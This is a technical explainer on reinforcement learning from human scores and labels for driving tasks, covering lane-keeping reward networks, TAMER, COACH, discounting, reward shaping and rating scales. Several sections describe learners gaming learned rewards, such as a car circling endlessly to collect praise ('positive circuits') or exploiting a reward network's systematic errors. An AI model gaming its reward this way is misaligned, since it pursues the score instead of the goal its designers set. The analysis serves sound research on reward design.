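The averages also make the trained cars look worse than they were. The last column covers 81 epochs, during which the cars were still learning and choosing at random every couple of seconds. It also stops at 1.8 million frames, about half of the practice the researchers describe. But the table doesn't show how much the counts vary between training runs, so small differences, such as 41 against 44.5, may be due to chance.

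### Training with a fifth of the labels

Hilleli and El-Yaniv also tested how much the quality of the reward network matters. They trained a second reward network on 20% of the labelled frames, about 6,000 labels or ten minutes of the instructor's time. Its validation accuracy was 66%, down from 97%. They then trained a new driver on its predictions and graded both drivers with the better reward network. The new driver did clearly worse.

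A network that is 66% accurate can still teach the car to drive in the wrong lane, because its errors are not random. It makes the same mistake every time it gets the same view, so if it labels the wrong lane as the right one on some stretch of road, it will reward the car for being in the wrong lane there on every lap. More practice makes the car better at collecting that reward. If the errors were random, a frame in the lane would get an average reward of 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 and a frame outside it would get −0.32, so the lane would still be rewarded more, and millions of frames of practice would average out the noise.

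The 66% could be even worse than it looks, because the paper does not give the proportions of good and bad labels. If the car was outside its lane in three-quarters of the frames, a network that always answered "bad" would be right 75% of the time.

The comparison between the two drivers was also somewhat unfair, because one of them was graded by the same network that had trained it. The gap in accuracy between the networks is so wide that the more accurate one was almost certainly the better judge, but the size of the difference between the drivers is hard to interpret. The test also doesn't show how many labels would have been enough, which could be 10,000 or 25,000, because it compared only two amounts of labelling.

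### Did the instructor teach something she could not do?

Hilleli and El-Yaniv think the main strength of their method is that an instructor can teach a task she cannot perform well, as long as she can recognise good performance. Their evidence is that the car learned to keep its lane after one hour of labels, although the imitation recordings contained no lane keeping.

The reward network gave the imitation policy an average of −0.45 per frame. If most of the network's outputs were close to +1 or −1, the car was in the right lane about 27% of the time, roughly as expected if it ignored the markings on a four-lane road. The trained driver scored higher, but the researchers say the comparison is "not exactly 'apples to apples'", because the imitation policy had learned from someone who was racing.

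The labels gave the car a goal that the demonstrations had lacked, but they may not have taught it to do anything the instructor couldn't. The paper describes her as unable to drive in a specific lane, but it does not report that she tried. Someone who can race around a track for two hours can presumably hold a lane at 50 km/h, even if steering with a keyboard makes it clumsy. The researchers could have tested the claim by asking her to drive in the lane and grading her with the same reward network.

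A comparison with a policy trained to imitate an hour of lane-keeping demonstrations would also have been useful. If that policy had kept its lane equally well, the four days of practice would have been unnecessary. The labels would be easier to justify for tasks that people can judge but cannot demonstrate, and lane-keeping was probably not one of them.

Robot arms provide better evidence that a learner can surpass its teacher's demonstrations. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt. The reward came from a network that had learned from human examples to tell success from failure. Other arms learned by imitation, in most tasks from the same amount of human demonstration and correction. The arms trained by reinforcement learning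 succeeded in all of their trials and took 5.4 seconds per task on average, while the imitators succeeded about half the time and took 9.6 seconds. Both groups had the same goal, so a difference in what they were taught to do cannot explain the gap.

### A driver graded by its own reward

Hilleli and El-Yaniv could not measure the car's position, so they judged its driving mainly by the average reward it earned from the same reward network that had trained it. The earlier version of the paper states that average reward is a sound measure if the reward network reliably reflects good driving, but whether the network does so is in doubt.

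Suppose that on one shaded bend the network mistakes the third lane for the second. The car learns to move over there and earns +1 for it. Its average reward goes up, and the researchers record an improvement. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes more generally that when training and evaluation rely on the same signal, their failures are correlated.

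The 97% validation accuracy offers some protection, but it was measured on frames recorded before the car began to practise, and practice pushes the car towards any situation that the network overrates. Hilleli and El-Yaniv mention that labelling and practice could be alternated several times, but they report only one round of each. They also don't report a direct check, which an hour of labelling the finished driver would have provided.

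The accident counts are a partial check because they come from the speed display rather than the reward network. They would show if a car kept running off the road, but not if it drove smoothly in the wrong lane.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) warn of another problem in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*: a learned reward can appear to work because researchers test it only on the policy trained alongside it, and may then fail to train a new policy from scratch. In the racing game, the reward network was finished before practice began, and it trained a randomly started car as well as one that started from imitation. The reward is therefore unlikely to have worked only for one particular learner, though both cars would learn any mistake it contained.

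Researchers can also examine how the reward network works. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) altered the inputs and mapped which pixels influenced the output, and found that learned rewards sometimes work in surprising ways. The same techniques could have shown whether the lane network's output depended on the lane markings or the trees.

The simplest remedy is to measure the car's position and use it only for testing. Later researchers got such measurements from the same game, Assetto Corsa. *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023), which describes software for a real racing car, used a Python interface that reports position and velocity. *A Simulation Benchmark for Autonomous Racing with Large-Scale Human Data* (2024) uses a plug-in to read the car's state and make it available to learning programs. These tools make it easy to write a lane-keeping formula for the game, either as a reward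 or as a test of a learned reward.

A recent study in another racing game, Trackmania, shows how much the missing test can matter. In *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) recorded about 20 minutes of human play. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, took the place of a human labeler and estimated the probability that the car was in the middle of the road. The researchers trained a policy that can be set to drive more or less in the middle of the road and that also predicts how much it is doing so. They used the car's true position, supplied by a plug-in, only for evaluation.

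When asked to stay in the middle as much as possible, the car was there 43% of the time. When asked to stay there as little as possible, it was there 37% of the time. The request had only a small effect, and a policy that merely imitated the human player was in the middle 45% of the time. The car's own predictions would have made the effect look much larger, nearly 30 percentage points instead of 6. Schmid and Frosio report how often those predictions were right, and their figures imply that the car was predicted to be in the middle about 80% of the time under the first request and a little over 50% under the second.

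That policy was small and predicted its own rewards. Hilleli and El-Yaniv used a separate reward network, so their car may not have been misjudged as badly. Still, keeping a separate measure for testing is now common when one is available. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) learned a reward for a simple car-racing game from people's comparisons of short drives. They used the game's own reward, which gives points for each new piece of track and deducts them for driving on grass, only to evaluate the result.

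A separate test can also show that training did harm. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) took a planner that had learned by imitation and trained it further with a reward for its planned trajectories. In tests where the car's actions affected what happened next, the planner's success rate fell from 84.4% to 78.1%. A reward that also accounted for how the car's position changes as it carries out its plans raised the rate to 95.2%.

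### From a racing game to real machines

In the earlier version of their paper, Hilleli and El-Yaniv wrote that their method could extend "even to real-world driving". In the 2018 version, they dropped that claim and called the training of real robots without a realistic simulator "a major open question". For the method to succeed, they wrote, an instructor must be able to supply rewards effectively and a network must be able to model them accurately. Both conditions were easy to meet for lane keeping, but they expected them to be hard to meet for complex tasks.

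The game left out much of what makes driving difficult. The car drove at a fixed speed on an empty road and controlled only its steering. It also hardly needed to plan ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten frames a second, about 65% of the weight in the return falls within the first second, in which the car travels 14 metres.

Crashes are the more immediate obstacle. Even the safest version of the training produced thousands of them, and a real car could not survive a small fraction of that many. In the same year, Kendall and colleagues avoided the problem with a safety driver, who took over before anything went wrong. Their car also learned far faster, in 15 minutes instead of four days, partly because they first tuned their learning program in a simulator and compressed the camera images before the policy used them. When the policy learned from raw images, it needed 37 minutes and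 still required one takeover on the 250-metre road.

Rewards learned from simple human labels have since worked on real robots. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Visual Navigation* (2022) trained a wheeled robot to prefer certain kinds of ground. For some of these preferences, people labelled a small part of the recordings and an image classifier labelled the rest, much as in reward induction. For driving on the sidewalk, people labelled every frame by hand, which was feasible only because there were few such recordings.

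The method Luo and colleagues used to train robot arms is the closest to the full method used in the racing game. An operator steered the arm by hand to produce about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which took around five minutes. A classifier trained on these examples was more than 95% accurate and gave a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. The operator then recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations and stayed nearby during practice to take over when the arm got stuck, doing the job that the safety network did in the game. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours to learn. Each task has a physical outcome, such as a memory card fully inserted in its slot, so success can be judged independently of the reward.

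The human help was essential. When Luo and colleagues repeated three of the tasks without demonstrations or takeovers, leaving the arm with only the learned reward, it never succeeded at any. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, it succeeded every time at flipping an object in a pan, 48% of the time at inserting the memory card, and never at assembling a car dashboard. The arms got a reward only at the end of a task. Learning was easier for the lane-keeping car because it got a reward for every frame, and it eventually learned from a random start.

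Some robots still learn from learned good-or-bad rewards. *PAKT* (2026), a system in which people correct a robot arm by hand, gives a reward of 1 when a success classifier is more than 85% confident and 0 otherwise. But simple navigation may not need a reward. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) trained mobile robots from camera images in as little as 15 minutes, using only demonstrations and takeovers by a human supervisor.

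## Can a score simply be used as a reward?

The car in Assetto Corsa learned to keep its lane by treating its instructor's labels as rewards and adding them up. This approach suited the task because the instructor judged only the car's position and the car had no destination. When people score driving more freely, "good" can mean several things, and a learner that adds up the scores may get the highest total by never finishing its trip.

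### Three things "good" can mean

Suppose a car has drifted out of its lane and is steering back, but hasn't yet reached the line. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of feedback, each of which would score this moment differently.

| What the instructor judges | Score for steering back | What the learner should do with scores |
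|---|---|---|
| The state: is this a good place to be? | Bad, because the car is outside its lane | Add them up over time |
| The action: was this the right move? | Good, because steering back is right | Pick the action with the highest predicted score |
| The improvement: is this better than usual? | Good if the car usually keeps drifting, neutral if it always steers back | Make the action more or less likely, in proportion to the score |

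The last kind of score corresponds to a standard quantity called the *advantage*:

advantage of an action = (expected return after taking it) − (expected return of driving as usual)

If the car's usual driving from this spot has an expected return of 4, and steering back raises that to 6, then steering back has an advantage of 2. Once the car always steers back, its usual driving has an expected return of 6, so the advantage falls to 0 even though the action is as good as before.

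A learner can fail if it misinterprets the scores. If the instructor scores states and the learner picks the action with the highest predicted next score, a car well outside its lane may not steer back. Steering back and driving straight on both lead to another bad frame, so both have a predicted score of −1 and the learner has no reason to prefer either. Shah and colleagues tested such mismatches with simulated feedback in a 10 × 10 grid. A learner that picked the action with the highest predicted score did badly when the feedback described states. Q-learning, the adding-up method used for the racing-game car, did well with all three kinds of feedback.

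Shah and colleagues also argue that Q-learning must succeed when the instructor gives 1 for every right action and 0 for every wrong one. A learner that always does what the instructor wants collects a 1 at every step, and it misses out on a 1 whenever it does something else. But the argument relies on the 1s continuing forever, and a car stops collecting them when it arrives.

Real instructors mix all three meanings. For *Incorporating Voice Instructions in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2022), Wang, Zhang and Yang asked six people to talk like driving coaches while watching videos of simulated cars. "You're on the sidewalk" describes a state, "You can't do that" condemns an action, and "Yeah, you are doing well" could be praise for improvement. The researchers put all such remarks on one scale, from +30 for strong praise to −30 for an accident or a serious mistake,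 and used them to adjust the rewards of a car in the CARLA simulator. They report that the car learned much faster. However, commands such as "take a right" also steered the car directly, so the result does not show how much the scores contributed.

### Picking the action with the best predicted score

The best-known method for scores that judge actions is TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A TAMER learner never adds scores up. Knox and Stone reason that a person who calls a move good has already considered where it leads, so the score is a direct label on the move. The learner needs only a model that predicts the score of each available action, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. Each new score corrects the model:

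error = score given − score predicted

new weights = old weights + step size × error × features

The features are numbers that describe the state and the action, and the weights determine how much each feature counts. If the model predicted 0.2 and the instructor gives 1, the error is 0.8, and the weights change so that the prediction rises. If the instructor gives no score, the model doesn't change, because she may have stopped paying attention. The learner usually doesn't need to try actions at random, because bad scores lower an action's prediction until another action has a higher one. However, the learner can miss good actions that the instructor doesn't know about.

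In one Tetris experiment, programs trained on human scores learned quickly but did not play as well as some other programs eventually did. Nine people taught TAMER learners, which cleared an average of 66 lines by the third game. A program that learned from the game's own points took about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other programs eventually did far better. One cleared more than 586,000 lines per game, but that one needed 3,000 games and had learned nothing in the first 500.

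In another experiment, 19 people trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley by rocking back and forth until it had enough speed. Over 20 attempts, these cars took less total time than cars trained by a standard method, although the better-tuned of the standard cars drove about as well after the first five attempts. At least a quarter of the trainers in each experiment could not program.

TAMER's original model was too simple to learn from raw pictures. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a deep network and minimised this quantity:

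loss = weight × (predicted score − score given)²

People react late, so the weight is the probability that the instructor meant the score for that particular moment. To reduce the number of scores needed, the researchers trained part of the network in advance, without human help, to compress two game screens from 51,200 numbers to 100. They also stored every score and used the stored scores to update the network every 10 frames, while instructors gave a new score about every 25 frames.

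Nine people then used Deep TAMER to train players of the Atari game Bowling, giving around 1,000 scores each in 15 minutes. On average, the players overtook their instructors after seven minutes, and six of the nine ended up better than the person who had trained them. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same screens. This is better evidence than the lane-keeping experiment that people can use scores to teach a task they can't do well themselves. But Bowling is a favourable case because it has only four actions and a player can repeat one good throw all game, whereas a car in traffic keeps meeting new situations.

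### Praise that depends on past performance

TAMER treats a score as a fixed fact about an action, but people's standards change. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each worker that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and it behaved that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. Workers scored each step on a slider from −50 to 50.

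The first step of the third round was therefore identical for everyone, but its score depended on whether workers saw it as progress. Workers whose dog had been bad praised it, with an average score of +9.8, while those whose dog had been good or alright all along criticized it, with averages of −10.8 and −18.3 respectively.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the advantage is a good model of human feedback. Their results show that scores depend on the learner's past performance, but not that scores equal advantages. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of exactly 0, yet workers gave the consistently alright dog clearly negative scores. The workers may have been comparing its behaviour with the best route as well as with its own past, or they may have been losing patience.

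The method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It has no reward model, and each score changes the policy directly:

change in policy = step size × score × (gradient of the action's probability) / (the action's probability)

The gradient is the direction in which the policy's internal numbers must move to make the action more likely. A positive score moves them in that direction, a negative score moves them the opposite way, and a score of 0 leaves them unchanged. The learner seldom takes unlikely actions, so they get few scores, and dividing by the probability compensates for this.

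If the scores equal advantages on average, this rule leads to a policy that no small change would improve. This still holds if the scores in a state are too high or too low, as long as they are off by the same amount for every action. This helps because an instructor cannot see the policy and has to judge what is usual by watching.

The researchers tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. An instructor holding a game controller taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned three of the five but failed at the two that the instructor built up from simpler parts, and it kept forgetting what it had learned.

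One of the paper's tests shows why TAMER forgets. Suppose the instructor approves of stopping at the ball with ten quick presses, so that TAMER predicts a score of 10 for stopping there. She then teaches the robot to drive forward when it sees a cylinder, with a predicted score of 5. When both objects are in view, the robot correctly stops, and she approves with a single press. TAMER corrects its prediction for stopping from 10 towards 1. The prediction falls below 5, so the robot drives off. In COACH, the same press makes the robot stop more often. This difference matters for driving because instructors tend to praise a behaviour less once they are satisfied with it.

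The comparison favours COACH somewhat, because the instructor was one of its inventors and the results were qualitative. Shah and colleagues point out that COACH ignores the discount factor, so it can prefer a distant reward when the task calls for a nearer one. They propose a corrected version that converges with scores for states, actions or advantages if the scores are consistent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to learn from raw images in the game Minecraft.

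### A car that never arrives

Methods that add up scores have a more serious problem because they can reward a car for taking longer. Suppose a reward model gives +1 to every good frame, at ten frames a second. A safe trip of 300 seconds earns 3,000, and a safe trip of 600 seconds to the same place earns 6,000. A car that circles the block forever earns more than either. This can happen even if the instructor scored every frame correctly, because each frame of the circling car shows good driving.

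If arriving ends the scoring and some loop of states has a positive total score, a learner that counts all future rewards equally does best by repeating the loop. The sum grows without limit, so it eventually exceeds any bonus for arriving. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) calls this the problem of *positive circuits*.

People praise more often than they criticise, which makes the problem more common. Knox and Stone looked back at 46 people who had trained TAMER learners on Tetris or the valley car. Forty-five had given more praise than criticism, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris learners cleared fewer than ten lines a game, but their trainers still gave them more praise than criticism.

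To test the effect on a learner, Knox and Stone took the reward models of the 19 people who had trained the valley car and trained new cars to maximise the sum of the predicted scores. With a discount factor of 1, the car never got out of the valley under any of the 19 models, which is the worst possible result. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same happened under 18 of them. The cars that failed also collected more predicted reward than the cars that succeeded. However, these instructors had trained learners that looked only at the next score, and they might have scored differently if they had seen the cars going in circles.

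In a second study, instructors could adapt their scoring because the robot responded to scores as they came in. Online workers taught a simulated robot to reach water in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each robot used one of five discount factors, and success fell as the discount factor rose. Some instructors adapted by criticising more, and one commented that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total.

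The lane-keeping car escaped this problem because it drove at a fixed speed and had nowhere to go. A robotaxi has to arrive.

### Discounting the future heavily

The simplest remedy is to discount later scores more heavily. Earlier researchers had mostly done this without explaining why. Knox and Stone found that discount factors for human scores were often between 0.7 and 0.9, while those for hand-written rewards were rarely below 0.9. TAMER is the extreme case, with a factor of 0.

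A moderate discount may not be enough. Suppose a car can either turn into its destination for a final score of 1, or drive past and circle for 0.5 per frame. With a discount factor of γ, circling forever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, that is 5, so the car drives past. It turns in only if γ is below 0.5, and at ten frames a second, a discount factor that low gives almost no weight to scores more than a second away.

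With heavy discounting, the instructor has to do the planning by approving or correcting each move, and the learner copies her moves without learning their purpose. Knox and Stone tested this by blocking the usual route for robots that had already learned to reach the water. Nine of the 19 successful robots with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, but none with a factor below 0.9 did. A car trained with heavy discounting could follow a familiar route but would probably not find another if roadworks closed a street.

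### Letting the trip continue

Those robots could learn with a discount factor of 0.99 because Knox and Stone had changed the task. When a robot reached the water, it went back to the start and treated what followed as part of the same endless session, so arriving no longer stopped it from collecting scores. In this version, success was generally high for every discount factor below 1. At 0.99, robots trained by 19 of 23 instructors reached the water five times within the limit of 300 moves.

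This removes the penalty for arriving but gives the car no incentive to arrive. If every frame earns +1, an endless series of quick trips has the same return as an endless drive around the block. The method therefore relies on instructors scoring progress higher than wandering.

It also relies on good planning. The successful robots could recalculate the value of all 30 squares many times between moves, which is impossible for a car on real roads. When Knox and Stone used a planner that concentrated on squares near the robot, the median time to first reach the water rose from 70 moves to 250. The planner gave unexplored squares a value of 0, so squares where the robot had already earned praise looked better than the unexplored route to the water.

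Better planning can make the robot perform worse if arriving ends the scoring. In a version of the task with a pit to avoid, a larger share of instructors got their robot to the water at least ten times with the weaker planner than with the stronger one. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was worse at finding the loops.

### Centring the scores on zero

If the scores are too generous, engineers can subtract a fixed amount from each one so that an ordinary good frame earns 0 and a bad frame earns less. The 300-second trip and the 600-second trip then both earn 0, so driving slowly no longer increases the total reward. But a car that stays parked also earns 0, so setting off doesn't increase its reward either. Even a small error can make the slower trip score higher again. If the reward model overrates good frames by 0.01, the 600-second trip earns 60 and the 300-second trip earns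 30.

Making every score negative gives the car an incentive to finish quickly. At −1 per frame, the 300-second trip totals −3,000 points. But a crash after ten seconds also ends the trip, with a total of only −100. Knox and Stone reject this fix because it assumes that every way of ending a trip is good.

A more principled way to centre the scores is to compare each action with the best one available. The best action then scores 0 and all others score less, so no loop can have a positive total, and a car that always takes the best action gets the highest possible return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies how researchers could end up using these scores as rewards without realising it. Researchers who learn from comparisons usually assume that people compare drives by adding up the rewards in each. If people instead judge how far each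 drive falls short of the best possible driving, the model learns the centred scores, which the researchers then treat as rewards. The paper investigates whether this explains why such training works as well as it does.

The drawback is that the instructor has to know the best action in every situation. If she does, the learner could choose the highest-scoring action, as TAMER does, and adding up the scores has no benefit.

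### Paying for arrival, or rating the whole trip

Another remedy is a separate bonus for reaching the destination. With no discounting, no bonus is large enough. With discounting, and +1 for each good frame, the bonus must exceed γ/(1 − γ) to make arriving better than circling:

| Discount factor | Smallest bonus that makes arriving worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | more than 9 |
| 0.99 | more than 99 |
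| 0.999 | more than 999 |
| 1 | no bonus is enough |

The arrival bonus brings back part of the hand-written reward that the scores were meant to replace. Engineers have to define arrival, detect it, and choose a bonus size that suits the discount factor γ and the scale of the scores. If the bonus is too large, the car may earn more reward by cutting across a pavement to arrive a minute sooner. If γ is small, the bonus has almost no effect until the car is close to its destination.

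People can also avoid scoring frames altogether. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) use ratings of whole stretches of behaviour. Their program takes one example from each rating class, such as bad, neutral and good, and adds up the predicted rewards in each. It then ranks the three totals and adjusts the reward model to reduce this quantity:

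loss = average of (rank of the predicted return − rank given by the person)²

If people rate a prompt trip "good" and a slow one "neutral", the reward model has to give the prompt trip the higher total reward, even though the slow trip has twice as many pleasant frames. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors, their method accepts exactly those reward models that put the rated examples in the right order. In tests on simulated robots, the method matched or beat earlier ones.

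The model still has to infer which moments of a trip led to its rating, and the guarantee covers only the trips that people rated. If none of those trips includes a car circling the block, the model can still give circling a high total.

### Adding scores to another reward

Engineers who already have a reward for the outcome they want may add human scores only to speed up learning. In that case, the scores should not change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell's *potential-based shaping* guarantees this by setting each bonus to γ times the next state's value, minus the current state's value.

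It works because the values cancel. Call the values of four successive states v₀, v₁, v₂ and v₃. The discounted bonuses over the three steps between them are:

(γv₁ − v₀) + γ(γv₂ − v₁) + γ²(γv₃ − v₂) = γ³v₃ − v₀

The intermediate values cancel, however long the trip. If the designer gives every final state a value of 0, the bonuses always add up to −v₀. That total depends only on where the car started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their order the same. If arriving and crashing had different values, the bonuses could change which outcome earns the higher return.

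Raw scores do not cancel. With a reward of 100 for arriving and +1 for each good frame, the 300-second trip earns 3,100 and the 600-second trip earns 6,100, so the scores far outweigh the original reward. Praise for improvement causes a subtler problem. If a coach says "good" whenever the car returns to its lane but says nothing when it drifts out, the car earns praise for weaving in and out but none for staying in its lane.

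Engineers can make scores of states safe by using them as the values in the formula. Suppose a frame inside the lane has a value of +1, a frame outside has −1, and γ is 1. Returning to the lane then gives a reward of +2, leaving it gives −2, and staying inside or outside it gives 0, so the car no longer gains reward overall by weaving in and out. Scores for actions do not fit the formula, because its values can depend only on the state.

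This guarantee, which Knox and colleagues call *policy invariance*, also limits what the scores can do. If the original reward ignores smoothness, adding people's smoothness scores in this form cannot make a smooth ride part of the best policy. The method suits engineers whose reward is correct but arrives too rarely to learn from, rather than those who turned to human scores because their formula left out something important.

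Developers can also train the car on human scores first and a second reward afterwards. Knox and Stone suggested in their 2009 paper that a learner could rely mainly on a person's scores at first and use the other reward for fine-tuning, and they studied this combination in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. The scores help the car through the early stage, when it drives worst, but they don't constrain what it learns later. That later training can therefore erase good habits that the second reward doesn't reinforce.

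## Which scale should the scorer use?

Because graded scores were harder to give live, Hilleli and El-Yaniv used only two labels, "good" and "bad", and trained a separate network for safety. They note that a single reward network could have learned graded rewards instead, with ordinary values for lane position and extremely low ones for dangerous situations.

Most later work on learning rewards from people uses ordered grades or comparisons, usually for short video clips that people can replay.

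| Scale | What the person does | What the answer can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad, for each frame | Watches live and changes the label when the answer changes | Which side of a line the car is on | How good or how bad |
| A few ordered grades, for each stretch of driving | Watches one clip and picks a grade, such as bad, neutral or good | Several levels of quality | How far apart the grades are, and differences within a grade |
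| A comparison of two drives | Watches two clips and picks the better one | Small differences | Whether either drive is any good |

### A crash that costs less than a drift

Binary labels suit lane keeping because an instructor needs to change her answer only when the car crosses a line. But every bad frame gets the same label, however bad it is. The lane network's output also stays between −1 and 1, so a bad frame can never score more than 2 points below a good one.

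With a discount factor of 0.9, a car that stays in its lane for good has a return of 10. A car that spends one second (ten frames) in the next lane, then returns for good, has a return of −3.0. If a crash ends the scoring, a car that hits a barrier on the next frame has a return of −1, so the crash is better than the drift. If the wreck stays on screen and keeps scoring −1, its return is −10. Compared with staying in the lane, the crash then lowers the return by 20 and the drift lowers it by 13, so the crash is only about one and a half times as bad. A designer who wanted fewer than one crash per million kilometres needed a crash penalty of about 10 million in a reward that gave 100 for a completed trip.

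Adding more grades within the same limits would not help much. If a crash scores −1 and drifting out of the lane should be a million times less serious, drifting has to score −0.000001. A reward network's typical error of 0.01 would then be 10,000 times the size of that score.

Removing the limits causes the opposite problem. Suppose the instructor labels crashes −1,000,000 and the network's prediction for one crash frame is off by 1%. The squared error is 100 million, the same as getting the lane completely wrong in 25 million frames. Training would mostly reduce the error on crashes, and the network would learn little about the lane.

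Engineers can avoid both problems by keeping danger out of the score. In the racing game, the safety network left the reward unchanged, so nobody had to decide how many points a crash was worth.

### Thirty points for "Cool!"

Wang and colleagues, who trained a simulated car with spoken remarks, did score accidents. They collected 20 recordings from their six speakers and sorted the remarks into types. A text classifier then assigned new remarks to these types with 94.4% accuracy. Strong praise such as "Cool!" was worth 30, mild approval such as "All right. It's ok" was worth 10, and "Oh, no" was worth −10. "What are you doing?" and "You ran into a wall" were each worth −30.

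The program used these numbers to adjust the weights in the car's hand-written reward, rather than adding them to the reward itself. The reward had three weighted parts: the car's speed, its distance from the centre of the road and its direction. After each remark, the program went back by a fixed delay to find the moment the speaker had reacted to. It then changed the weights to bring the reward for that moment as close as possible to the remark's number, and kept the new weights until the next remark.

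This works only if the remark is about something the formula measures. Suppose the car runs a red light while travelling at the right speed, in the middle of the road and pointing straight ahead. The coach objects, and the remark is worth −30. The formula has no term for traffic lights, so the program can reach −30 only by making the weights negative. Unless something prevents this, the car is then penalised for good speed and position until the next remark.

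Wang and colleagues explain why they used several levels, since some remarks indicate how serious a problem is, but they don't derive the sizes. Multiplying all four numbers by ten would not change which driving is best, provided that the car had no other reward. The ratios do matter, and Knox and colleagues' indifference point gives a way to test them. Suppose a car can wait behind a cyclist and hear nothing, which is worth 0, or try to overtake. Overtaking ends in either "Cool!" or a collision with a wall. If the remarks were the rewards, the two choices would be equal when

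p × 30 − (1 − p) × 30 = 0

which gives p = 1/2. The car would overtake whenever it was more likely than not to avoid the wall, and no driving coach would accept that.

The other possible justification for the numbers is the car's performance, but Wang and colleagues report no tests of other values, so their results give no reason to prefer −30 for hitting a wall to −3,000. With spoken instructions, the car followed its lane in 100 of 100 tests, compared with 60 for the same learning program without them. It avoided other vehicles and pedestrians in 73 tests, compared with 57. On a full lap with traffic, the gain was small, from 16.9% of the lap covered on average to 18.9%. The coaches could also steer and brake by voice, so some of the improvement may not have come from the scores.

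### Turning grades into a reward

The grades "bad", "neutral" and "good" have an order, but they don't show how much better one is than the next. Converting them to 0, 1 and 2 therefore makes the two steps equal, which the scorer never said they were.

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing these numbers by hand. Their reward model predicts a reward for each step and adds up the predictions, with discounting, to get a return for each drive. The program then rescales the returns so that the lowest in the rated set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

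position = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

Each grade gets a band of positions. The program sets the boundaries so that each band contains as many drives as the person put in that grade. If she called 60 of 100 drives bad, 30 neutral and 10 good, the bottom band contains the 60 drives with the lowest predicted returns. At first these may not be the 60 she called bad. Training brings the two groups together by using the bands to predict her grades:

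strength of a grade = exp(−k × (position − bottom of its band) × (position − top of its band))

probability of a grade = its strength / (sum of the strengths of all the grades)

loss = sum of −log(probability of the grade she gave)

The constant k reflects how noisy the grades are. The strength is above 1 inside a band, because one bracket is positive and the other negative there, and below 1 outside it.

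Suppose there are three bands of equal width, k is 30, and the scorer graded two drives neutral. The first drive has a position of 0.5, the middle of the neutral band. The model gives "neutral" a probability of 93%, and the drive adds 0.07 to the loss. The second has a position of 0.65, still inside the band but near the top. Its probability of "neutral" is only 58%, and it adds 0.54. The model has put both drives in the correct grade, but training still pulls the second one towards the middle.

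In White and colleagues' formula, the probability of a grade is highest at the centre of its band, except for the best and worst grades, where it keeps rising towards the end of the scale. Their paper says the peak is at the centre for every band. In this example, the probability of a good grade is 97% in the middle of the top band and 99.9% at the top of the scale. Bad drives therefore collect at the bottom, neutral ones near the middle and good ones at the top.

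In each case the loss treats differences within a grade as errors. One neutral drive may be almost good and another almost bad, but the loss is lower if the model gives them the same return. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, as a result, a model that exactly matches the person's own idea of good driving may not have the lowest possible loss. This happens if that idea gives neutral drives returns slightly above the middle of the band.

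Another objection, from Wu, White and colleagues (2025) in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, is that this kind of loss treats grades as unrelated categories, although a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1. This seems overstated, because the bands already put the grades in order. In the three-band example, the loss for a good drive is 3.4 if it is placed in the middle of the neutral band and 13.4 if it is placed in the middle of the bad band.

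Their remedy adds a second loss that compares the predicted return with a number calculated from the grade. For a stretch of 50 steps, their formula turns grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 into about 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3. The combined loss beat the original on six simulated control tasks, but a program had generated all the ratings. The formula also brings back the original difficulty, because it makes the step from the worst grade to the next five times as large as the step after it, and nobody had said it should be.

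### Asking only for the right order

Kharyal and colleagues' method, Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4), takes one drive from each grade, ranks the drives by predicted return, and compares the ranks with the grades. It doesn't use bands or numbers.

In their example, a person has graded three drives 1, 2 and 0, which could stand for neutral, good and bad. The reward model's predicted returns put the drives in places 0, 2 and 1. The model has the good drive on top but has put the neutral drive below the bad one, so the loss is

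((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 2/3

Training raises the predicted return of the neutral drive and lowers that of the bad one. Once the neutral drive has the higher predicted return, the loss is 0, whether the two returns differ by 0.1 or by 1,000. The loss doesn't compare drives with the same grade, so it doesn't push their predicted returns closer together.

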